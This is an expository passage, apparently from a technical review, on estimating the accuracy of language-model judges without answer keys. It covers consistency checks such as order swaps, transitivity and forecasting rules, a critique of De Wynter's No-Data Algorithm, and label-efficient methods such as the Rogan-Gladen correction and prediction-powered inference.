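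Giving every judge a reference answer reduces errors that come from missing knowledge. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), one way of using references raised the average accuracy of 11 judges from 72.3% to 77.7%, and another raised the agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. But if the shared reference omits a correct answer, the judges may all reject that answer, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that averaging their scores can't remove such an error. Greater agreement may therefore come from better judging or from a common source of mistakes. *Who can we trust?* (2026) proposes a way to estimate judges' reliability without a key, and cautions that better agreement under its method doesn't show that shared biases are gone.

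### Predicting errors from disagreement

Another family of methods doesn't assume independence. Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which involves random choices, so training the same network twice gives two slightly different versions. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that the share of new items on which the two versions disagree is close to the share that each gets wrong. If this held generally, anyone could estimate a model's error rate by training it twice and counting disagreements.

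Suppose there are only two labels, and two versions of a judge each have error rate e and are both wrong on a share e₁₂ of the items. They then disagree on a share 2e − 2e₁₂. This equals e only if e₁₂ is half of e, meaning that each version shares exactly half its mistakes with the other. Independence would require a different amount of sharing, and the right amount cannot be determined from the two judges' responses alone.

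The rule gives inconsistent answers for the judges at the start of this section. Judges 1 and 2 disagree on 16% of items and Judges 1 and 3 on 32%, but all three have a true error rate of 20%. The rule is meant for averages over many versions of one model, not for unrelated judges.

The theory behind the estimate relies on *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. With many trained versions of the evaluator, the share that vote for a label is treated as the group's confidence in it. Suppose that 80% of the versions vote pass and 20% vote fail on each item in some set. Two versions picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these items. If the group is calibrated, pass is correct on 80% of them, and a random version is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, which equals the disagreement rate. If pass were correct on only half of the items,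 the error rate would be 50%, but the disagreement rate would still be 32%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the equality follows almost immediately from the kind of calibration the theory assumes. They call the approach circular because checking whether the group is calibrated on new data requires comparing its confidence with the correct labels, which the method was meant to do without. The original authors added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the criticism.

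Calibration measured on old data may not hold on new data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 versions of an image classifier and tested them on familiar images and on a second dataset that included images from another source. Calibration got worse as the versions disagreed more, even on the familiar images, and was worse overall on the second dataset. Calibration was therefore least reliable on the items where a user would most want a warning.

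Kirsch and Gal also found that the actual error rate rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, and that the gap between the two levelled off. Disagreement can therefore be a useful sign of errors even where the theory doesn't explain why. But using it to estimate the error rate on a new set of items still requires knowing the gap on those items. Kirsch and Gal conclude that anyone who has the labels to check calibration might just as well use them to measure the error directly.

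## Asking a judge related questions to expose errors

If a judge's answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. A user can find such contradictions without an answer key or a second judge by asking questions whose correct answers are related in a known way.

### Swapping the order of two answers

Many model judges compare two answers and choose the better one. The order of the answers shouldn't matter, so a user can submit each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs this way and chooses a different answer the second time on 30 of them. At least one of the two verdicts on each of those 30 pairs is wrong, so at least 30 of the 200 verdicts are wrong and the judge's accuracy is at most 85%.

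The verdicts on the other 70 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so if every pair has a better answer, the judge made between 30 and 170 errors.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) ran this test on four judges with 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, the share of flipped verdicts ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Random verdicts would flip about 50% of the time.

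Some of those flips may be harmless. If two summaries are equally good, a judge forced to choose between them has no correct answer. The user can add "equal" as an option, but then a judge that calls every pair equal is perfectly consistent. The paper therefore also measures how often a judge names the same winner in both orders.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that position bias has almost disappeared from language-model judges released in 2026, but all five that it tested still had a verbosity bias. Swapping the order of the answers can't reveal verbosity bias, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order.

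Repeating a question with the answers in the same order is a much weaker check than swapping them. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict on every repeat, but will change its verdict whenever the answers are swapped. Norman and colleagues found that judges with high agreement on repeats often have a severe position bias.

### Rankings that go round in circles

Another check is to have the judge compare three or more answers to the same question, two at a time. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong, assuming the answers can be ranked in a single order of quality. Preferences without such cycles are called *transitive*.

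Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used swaps and transitivity to score 13 language models without human labels. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. SAGE reports the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts. It also finds the ranking, with ties allowed, that is closest to the 30 verdicts, and counts how many verdicts would have to change to match it. If a correct ranking exists, the judge made at least that many errors.

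On the harder half of SAGE, one model wrote all six answers, so they are close in quality. The last column below shows the number of changes divided by 30.

| Judge | Pairs with contradictory verdicts | Fewest changes per question | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 4.1 | 14% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 44% | 6.7 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8.9 | 30% |

(The paper's abstract says that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Its results give that figure only for Gemini.)

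Nearly all of these changes come from order swaps. Gemini's verdict flipped when the order was swapped on 25% of the 15 pairs per question, which alone requires 3.75 changes, so circles added only about a third of a change. Flips can also hide circles, because a flipped pair can be counted in whichever direction fits the closest ranking.

SAGE's scores ranked the 13 models in much the same order as tests with answer keys. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was about 0.80 with error rates on LLMBar and 0.88 to 0.89 on RewardBench 2. SAGE's scores are therefore useful for choosing among judges. But the 13 models ranged from small open models to the best of their time, and a stronger model tends to be both more consistent and more accurate. Users can't tell from the correlation how accurate any particular judge is.

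The method is cheap. Feng and colleagues estimate that a full run costs less than $7, compared with about $82,000 for the same work by people. They also gave part of the test to 20 graduate students, whose verdicts were contradictory on 33% of the hard pairs, and concluded that human labels are a doubtful gold standard. However, different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the 33% includes ordinary disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

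A user can also ask a judge to score each answer separately, then check whether the scores match its comparisons. On hard SAGE questions, they matched 42% of the time for GPT-5-Chat and 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini did better on swaps. *TrustJudge* (2025) measures the same conflict and reports a way to reduce both the conflict and the circles without retraining the judge. For groups of five answers, its method lowered the rate of transitivity violations by 11 to 37 percentage points.

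### Chess engines, forecasts and bail

The same idea works when the judge knows more than the person checking it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) started with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. No person can reliably judge its evaluation of a difficult position, but a novice can see that rotating the board doesn't change who is winning when there are no pawns and no castling.

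The chess program Leela rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a test of 200,000 positions where rotating or mirroring the board should not affect the rating, doing so changed it by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After Black made that move, Leela put the chance at zero, because the move allowed a checkmate. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the failures only by a factor of three to seven. Deliberately looking for failures found up to nine times more than random sampling.

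Fluri and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events. The table shows how often the answers broke each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: the chances that something happens and that it doesn't add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrase: rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| Monotonicity: a world record can't get worse in later years | 42% | 16% |
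| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

Models can give slightly different answers each time they are asked the same question, so some contradictions could be due to chance. To check this, the researchers asked identical questions four times and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the large violations in the paraphrase test.

Fixing one kind of inconsistency didn't fix the others. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together cut its negation failures from 11% to 3%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 13% to 17%.

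For bail decisions, the related question described the same suspect with a worse criminal record. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail given the original record but granted it given the worse one. These pairs of decisions are indefensible, even if nobody knows the right decision in each case.

These checks are reliable only if the questions are related in the way the check assumes. A paraphrase that slightly changes the meaning can make a correct judge look inconsistent, so Fluri and colleagues reviewed their paraphrases by hand. They also warn that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors.

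### How well inconsistency predicts accuracy

Forecasts are useful for testing whether consistency indicates accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to a range of language-model forecasters. They measured inconsistency by how much a trader could profit from it. For example, if a forecaster gives each candidate in a two-way race a 60% chance, a trader can sell it a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out only $1.

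They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the table, a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Prediction-market questions | Questions from news articles |
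|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The best check was a very good guide to forecasting accuracy, but the negation check was unreliable. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on negation tended to forecast slightly worse. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, so by this measure the ten checks together were only a little more informative than an exam unrelated to forecasting. With a second measure of inconsistency, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always guessing 50%, and they caution that the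 selection was small.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and five others, but fails the first three in the table. For instance, it would put the chance of two events both happening at 50%, although multiplying its answers gives 50% × 50% = 25%. This helps to explain why those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

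Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove contradictions. This improved results on the checks they targeted, but didn't reliably improve the Brier score or results on other checks. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a method that improves both consistency and accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training a small model to forecast reduced its violations by 25% to 75% on four checks, but increased them by 46% on the negation check.

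Simple checks expose fewer errors as models improve. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier models on questions with exactly known probabilities, and the models almost always passed the simple checks. A harder check compares a model's direct estimate of an event's probability with an estimate obtained as a weighted average over the event's possible causes. The most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average discrepancy of 0.08 in log-odds, or about two percentage points when the probability is near 50%.

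*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) examines the probabilities that models assign to related statements. It finds that models often fail on negation, and that larger models are less consistent than smaller ones on some rules. It cautions against concluding that the larger models reason worse.

### Judges that are consistently wrong

A judge that ranks answers purely by length would get a perfect score on SAGE, because its preferences never depend on the order in which the answers appear and are never circular. A judge that always prefers the worse answer would also get a perfect score, because reversing a consistent ranking gives another consistent ranking.

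Real judges can score consistently and still agree only weakly with people. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score each response three times and compared the results with the average of nine human scores. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores on 97.3% of responses, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.28. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, with identical scores on 92.3% of responses, but had a slightly higher correlation of 0.34.

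One remedy is to ask a question whose answer *should* change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes some edits that preserve the quality being judged and others that alter it, for example by making a claim broader or more strongly worded. Judges scored 0.945 for staying steady under the first kind of edit but only 0.319 for responding to the second. They tended to notice when a claim became broader but miss when it became more strongly worded. This check would expose a judge that ignores content, but someone has to decide which way each edit should move the verdict. The paper used human annotators for this.

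### The No-Data Algorithm

*Labelling Data with Unknown References* (De Wynter, 2025) proposes a more ambitious test, in which the judge writes the related question itself. The No-Data Algorithm is meant to establish whether a judge knows how to label a set of items when no labelled examples exist. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique in which one party convinces another that it knows something by passing random challenges.

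The algorithm needs a *rubric*, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. It assumes that the correct label depends only on the results for those criteria, through a rule such as "pass if all are met". A second program, the *verifier*, checks the judge. For each item, they go through several rounds:

1. The judge writes a new item that it considers similar to the original, and gives it a label. It can't change either afterwards.
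2. The verifier picks one of two challenges at random. The results challenge checks that both items get the same result on every criterion. The structure challenge checks that every relevant part of the original has a counterpart in the new item, with compound criteria split into their components.
3. If the judge fails, the item counts as a failure. If it passes, the next round begins.

The *success rate* is the share of items on which the judge passes every round, and de Wynter treats it as the main measure of trust. The algorithm can also flip the label of a failed item, with a probability the user sets.

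De Wynter's first experiment uses strings of zeros and ones, which make the two challenges easy to see. The rubric has three criteria: the string has an even number of ones; it either starts with 0 or contains 10101, but not both; and it has more than five ones. Suppose the item is 110101 and a judge that doesn't know the task offers one of two fakes.

| String | Even number of ones | Starts with 0 | Contains 10101 | Just one of those two | More than five ones |
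|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110101 (original) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| 0110 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1101011 | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The string 0110 passes the results challenge because it matches the original on all three criteria. It fails the structure challenge because it does not contain 10101. The string 1101011 fails the results challenge because it has five ones. But it contains the whole original, so it passes the structure challenge if any run of digits counts as a relevant part.

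### Where the quarter comes from

According to De Wynter's central lemma, a judge that lies about its knowledge escapes detection with probability (1/4)^r after r rounds. The experiments use three rounds, which would make the probability 1/64, or about 1.6%.

According to the first part of the proof, both challenges are necessary because each misses a kind of fake that the other catches. The second part covers two kinds of cheating judge, one that gets only the structure right and one that gets only the results right, and gives each a one-in-four chance of surviving a round.

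A judge that offers 0110 passes whenever the verifier draws the results challenge, which happens half the time. It would escape detection over three rounds with probability 1/8, about eight times the stated figure.

The proof gets a quarter by multiplying the chance of drawing a particular challenge by the chance that a cheating judge gets lucky on it. It takes both to be one half, but the second value is an unstated assumption. This calculation counts only lucky passes and omits the rounds in which the judge faces the challenge it prepared for. A quarter would be right if the judge's preparation worked only half the time and the judge always failed the other challenge. If the preparation always works and the judge has an even chance on the other challenge, it has a three-quarters chance of passing each round and a 42% chance of passing all three.

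This flaw is easy to fix, because adding rounds still makes a cheat less likely to escape detection. A cheat that passes each round half the time has a 1.6% chance of passing six rounds, which is the chance the lemma gives for three.

A bigger problem is that neither challenge tests the label. Both compare the new item with the original, using only the rubric. A judge could write excellent similar items, give every item the wrong label and still pass every round. De Wynter's results on strings show how far apart the two abilities can be:

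| Judge, under the rubric it had learned | Success rate | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree (a simple classifier) | 100% | 62% |
| o3-mini (an OpenAI language model) | 81% | 99.8% |

The decision tree mislabelled more than a third of the items but never failed a challenge, because its method of producing similar strings was perfect. A user who chose a judge by its success rate on challenges would choose the wrong one.

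The success rate can also mislead in the other direction. When GPT-4o had to generate strings itself, it succeeded on about 6% of items under the rubric it had seen and 34% under one it hadn't, although the test is supposed to give the unfamiliar rubric the lower success rate. It was a poor judge in both cases, with 60% and 56% of labels correct.

### The West Frisian test

The second experiment is closer to real use. It tests West Frisian, which has about half a million speakers and very little labelled data. De Wynter had professionals translate 1,015 prompts and GPT-4o's responses into West Frisian, and had four native speakers label them. A response passed only if it met all six criteria in the rubric, including that it is in West Frisian, is correct and isn't cut off.

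GPT-4.1 was both judge and verifier. De Wynter also tried a small Qwen model with no known ability in West Frisian as the judge, keeping GPT-4.1 as the verifier. Each judge worked once with the proper rubric and once with a rubric that asked for responses in Dutch with as many references to Dutch culture as possible. The ranges cover three settings for how often the algorithm flips a failed label.

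| Judge | Success rate, proper rubric | Success rate, other rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86–88% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Qwen | 34–35% | 1.8–2.1% |

The gap between the two models under the proper rubric is the most encouraging result, because the human labels confirm that GPT-4.1 was the better judge. It labelled 76% of items correctly, while the algorithm's final labels with Qwen were correct on 56% to 63%.

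The near-zero figures are less informative than they look. According to a note on the prompts, the verifier always expected the proper rubric, even when the judge was using the other one. A judge that wrote a suitable Dutch response would then fail because the response wasn't in West Frisian. A native speaker of both languages would fail for the same reason, so the 1% mostly shows that the two rubrics are different.

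The success rate also says little about which labels are wrong. De Wynter proves a formula for the most accuracy that flipping failed labels can achieve, assuming that the judge lies on exactly the items it mislabels. If α is the judge's own accuracy and φ is the probability of flipping a failed label, the limit is

α + (1 − α) × φ × (1 − (1/4)^r)

With GPT-4.1's accuracy of 76.3%, a flip probability of 70% and three rounds, the predicted accuracy after flipping is about 93%. The actual accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.4%. The algorithm flipped 9.3% of the 515 test labels, or about 48. If the labels were otherwise the same as in the run without flipping, about 34 of the flipped labels had been correct.

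### What the algorithm takes on trust

De Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm measures only what the rubric specifies. The West Frisian rubric was unintentionally ambiguous because it required the response to be correct, but also to follow the user's instructions "even if its answer is wrong". If a rubric leaves out something important, a judge can satisfy every challenge and still give bad labels.

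The verifier also has to apply the rubric correctly. For the strings, it was a simple program with fixed rules, so anyone could check its work. For West Frisian, it was a language model. When GPT-4.1 judged individual criteria, it matched the human labels 89.5% of the time on average. If GPT-4.1 mistakes a Dutch phrase for West Frisian when it writes an item, it may well make the same mistake when it checks that item.

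De Wynter anticipates the objection that the method is circular and replies that the verifier and the judge are solving different tasks. Writing a similar item does differ from checking one against a list, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. The Qwen experiment also shows that the verifier can reject a different model. But the same mistake about a language can affect both tasks. The published prompts also weaken the reply, since labelling and verifying share one template and only writing new items has its own.

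De Wynter's other defence is that the verifier had been tuned on the proper rubric before the test. The tuning consisted of choosing the prompts that worked best on data with known correct labels, both for the final label and for each criterion. This is a sensible way to gain confidence in a verifier, but it means the West Frisian result relied on human labels. Someone with a new language and no labels could run the same challenges but couldn't tune the verifier this way.

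## Buying a small set of trusted answers

All the checks so far use only the judges' own responses, so they can't measure how often a judge is right without assuming something about its mistakes. An *anchor set* is a small sample of items whose labels the user trusts, which the user can compare with the judge's verdicts. The labels usually come from human experts and cost far more than a model's verdicts, so much of the research is about how to work with few of them.

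### One label to choose between two solutions

The three-judge formula leaves two mirror-image solutions, and an anchor set of only a few labels can be enough to choose between them. In the census test, all three networks answered b on 8,208 records. About 1% of those records were really a under one solution, and about 99% under the other. By the real key, 135 of them were a, so looking up the true label of one record would favour the wrong solution 1.6% of the time, and the majority of three labels would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

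Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues describe an even easier case, in which one of the two solutions has a judge right on every item and the other has the same judge wrong on every item. Checking one item then shows which solution is correct, and so determines the other judges' accuracies too.

A few labels aren't enough to test the assumption, behind both solutions, that the judges' errors are independent. In the earlier example with traps, each judge was right on 80% of items, but every test based on response counts supported a figure of 90%. With three labels, the user would correctly reject the mirror image, 10%, but still believe 90%. A hundred randomly chosen labels would usually expose the mistake, because a judge with 90% accuracy would match about 90 of them, give or take three, while each judge in the example would match about 80.

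### Correcting a pass rate

A judge passes 70% of a system's outputs. It accepts 90% of the good ones and rejects 60% of the bad ones, so it also passes 40% of the bad ones. If g is the true share of good outputs, then

0.7 = 0.9 × g + 0.4 × (1 − g)

which gives g = 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. In general,

true share = (pass rate + accuracy on fail − 1) / (accuracy on pass + accuracy on fail − 1)

The denominator is the judge's strength, as defined for the three-judge formula. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

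Without the correction, this judge overrates any system with less than 80% good outputs and underrates any system with more. It also halves the differences between systems. If a system improves from 60% good outputs to 70%, its pass rate rises only from 70% to 75%. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the usual 95% confidence interval around a raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

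The user needs an anchor set to estimate the 90% and the 60%, and any error in them carries through to the answer. If the judge rejects 50% of bad outputs rather than 60%, the same 70% pass rate means that 50% of the outputs are good. An anchor set of 100 random outputs would contain only about 40 bad ones. A judge that rejects 60% of bad outputs in the long run would reject 20 or fewer of those 40 about one time in eight. That alone would lower the estimated share of good outputs to 50% or less.

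An error of one percentage point in the accuracy on fail moves the answer by about (1 − g) / strength, which is 0.8 points here. The same error in the accuracy on pass moves it by g / strength, or 1.2 points, in the opposite direction. With 100 random labels, these errors combine to a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 7.7 points.

A user who ignored the judge and counted the good outputs among the 100 would have a standard error of 4.9 points, so for this judge the correction is worse than not using the judge at all. Lee and colleagues reduce the error by using a pilot of about ten good and ten bad outputs to choose how many of each the anchor set contains. Here the best split is close to half and half, which would lower the standard error only to 7.5 points.

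Lee and colleagues also work out how accurate the judge must be for the correction to beat counting. If half the outputs are good and the judge is equally accurate on both labels, it must be at least 85% accurate, and more if the true share of good outputs is further from half. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

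The correction is inefficient because it uses the anchor set only to measure the judge and ignores how many of the anchor outputs were good.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that information. It takes the judge's average verdict on all the outputs and adds the average error on the labelled ones. Good or pass counts as 1, bad or fail counts as 0, and the error is the true label minus the verdict. In a typical sample of 100 labelled outputs, our judge passes 16 bad ones and fails 6 good ones, so the average error is (6 − 16) / 100, or −10 points. Adding this to the judge's overall pass rate of 70% gives an estimate of 60%.

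If the labelled outputs are a random sample, PPI is right on average no matter how bad the judge is. The number of labels it saves depends on the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When there are so many judge verdicts that their average has no chance error, the number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance of the quantity the user averages over the labelled outputs.

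- If the user averages the labels alone, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- If the user averages the errors, they are −1 on 16% of outputs, +1 on 6% and 0 on the rest. Their mean square is 0.22 and their mean is −0.1, so the variance is 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.21.

The ratio is 0.875, so PPI needs 12.5% fewer labels, a small reward for having a judge that is right on 78% of outputs.

Plain PPI gives the judge too much weight. It treats every extra pass as an extra good output, but only 54 of every 70 passed outputs are good (77%), and so are 6 of every 30 failed ones (20%). Turning a fail into a pass therefore raises the expected number of good outputs by 0.57. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight w:

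estimate = share of good labelled outputs + w × (pass rate on all outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)

Setting the weight w to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight here is 0.57. Suppose 63 of 100 labelled outputs are good. The judge passed 75 of those 100 but only 70% of all outputs, so the sample is probably better than average. Plain PPI subtracts the full five-point difference and gives 58%, while the best weight subtracts 2.9 points and gives 60.1%.

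With this weight, the only remaining variance is the variance among outputs that received the same verdict:

0.7 × (54/70) × (16/70) + 0.3 × (6/30) × (24/30) = 0.171

Since 0.24 / 0.171 = 1.4, each label is worth 1.4 labels used alone. The table compares the methods for this judge.

| Method | Variance per label | 95% margin with 100 labels | Labels needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
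| Pass-rate correction | 0.60 | ±15.2 points | about 920 |
| Labels alone | 0.24 | ±9.6 points | about 370 |
| Plain PPI | 0.21 | ±9.0 points | about 320 |
| PPI with the best weight | 0.171 | ±8.1 points | about 260 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that on large samples plain PPI always has lower variance than the pass-rate correction. It also shows that for pass/fail verdicts, PPI with the best weight reaches the theoretical minimum variance. In practice the user has to estimate the weight from the same few labels, which adds some error.

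### The limit on what a judge can save

A better judge would save more, but the saving is limited when the system under test is at least as good as the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can then cut the number of labels by more than half. This holds when the judge's verdicts are correct at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are good. The result applies to pass/fail labels on randomly chosen outputs, and to methods that use only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the outputs.

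The proof treats the share of good outputs and the judge's two label accuracies as three unknowns. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, then equals the variance of PPI with the best weight. The saving therefore depends only on the correlation ρ between labels and verdicts, and each label combined with the judge's verdicts can replace at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used alone. For the judge above, ρ² is 0.286, which gives 1.4 again.

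The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half under the condition. Suppose a system produces 95 good outputs and 5 bad ones, and the judge also makes 5 mistakes. In the best case, the judge fails all 5 bad outputs, and its mistakes are 5 good outputs that it also fails. An output that it fails is then equally likely to be good or bad. The remaining variance is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the labels alone, so each label is worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. This value approaches 2 as the system and the judge both approach perfection, and Dorner and colleagues check with calculus that no other pattern of mistakes does better.

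In their experiments, the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the value of a label stayed below 2 except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it stayed below 2 for every model, though it came close for some. The limit doesn't apply to the worked example, because the judge there is more accurate than the system it grades, but the value of a label is still only 1.4.

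A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of trusted labels needed. If 90% of outputs are good and a judge passes a random 90%, it matches the truth on 82% of outputs and its pass rate is exactly right, but just as many labels are needed as without it. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct rankings either. A judge with 85% agreement can misstate a system's score by up to 15 points in either direction, so without trusted labels it can reliably rank two systems only if their scores differ by more than 30 points.

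Dorner and colleagues mention some exceptions. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, developers may have enough data to train a specialised judge, and many people need to evaluate models weaker than the best. A more general version of their theorem covers judges that output probabilities. If such a judge's error rate, calculated from its recalibrated probabilities, is half that of the system being evaluated, one label can be worth up to four labels without the judge.

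The same limit applies to the combined verdict of a panel of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine-model panel never did better than its best member.

Judges from 2026 can still be weak on some tasks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences between chatbot answers. If wins and losses were equally common and the model erred equally often on both, adding its judgments would make each human label worth only about 1.16 labels. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using the judge only on those comparisons.

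*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human labels needed for a target precision. It describes replacing human raters with a model as acceptable when the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for work such as safety and mental health assessment.

### Choosing which outputs to label

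A user can get most of the judge's benefit without PPI by using its verdicts to choose the sample. For the judge above, the user would label 70 randomly chosen outputs that it passed and 30 that it failed, then count the good ones. The variance is again 0.171 per label, because the sample has the same share of passes and fails as the full set of outputs, leaving only the variation within each group.

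In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on three sets of human preferences and on answers from 19 question-answering systems. They divided the outputs into ten bands by the judge's score and labelled the same proportion of each band, up to a quarter. They then averaged the human labels in each band and weighted the averages by band size. Adding the best fixed PPI-style correction to this estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

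More elaborate sampling had mixed results. Labelling more outputs in the bands where human verdicts vary most can reduce the error, but the judge's confidence does not reliably identify those bands. Some procedures used a pilot sample of human labels to find them first. On the question-answering data, one of these procedures improved the estimates for 17 of the 19 systems, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference data, it helped in one of eight settings. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the simple method.

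Labelling only the outputs that a judge passed would be a mistake, because it would show that 77% of those outputs are good but not how many good outputs the judge rejected. If the user labels a larger fraction of the passed outputs than of the rejected ones, or the reverse, the final average has to weight each group by its share of all outputs.

Public leaderboards may use earlier votes to decide which two models people compare next, but most versions of PPI assume that the sampling doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings built from votes collected adaptively.

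### Why old anchors can mislead

Reusing last year's labels can make PPI's estimate wrong if the old outputs differ from the new ones. For example, the anchor set might come from an earlier version of the system, when only 40% of outputs were good, while the judge's accuracy on good outputs and on bad outputs has stayed the same. If the judge passed 60% of the old outputs, it overestimated the share of good ones by 20 points. PPI would subtract those 20 points from the new pass rate of 70% and give 50%, when the true share is 60%.

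The pass-rate correction would still give 60%, because it needs only the two label accuracies. Lee and colleagues recommend it partly for this reason. It ignores the share of good outputs in the anchor set, which makes it inefficient but also protects it when that share changes.

But a judge's label accuracies can also change from one system to another, for example if one system's mistakes are more plausible. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology and maths questions with known answers. When Mistral Large was the judge, its strength was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

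| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction, shared anchors | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction, separate anchors | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate anchors | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

With a shared anchor set, the correction increased the biology error and favored the wrong model with high confidence. PPI++ with separate anchors identified the better model but overestimated its lead, and the interval did not include the true value. Fiedler concludes that every estimate is doubtful when the judge is this weak.

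In the maths result, the judge's strengths for the two models were close enough that chance could explain the difference, yet the shared correction still produced a clear lead when the models were nearly tied. So a test that finds no difference in strength doesn't make it safe to share anchors. Users should draw the labelled outputs for each system separately, at random from the outputs they want to evaluate.

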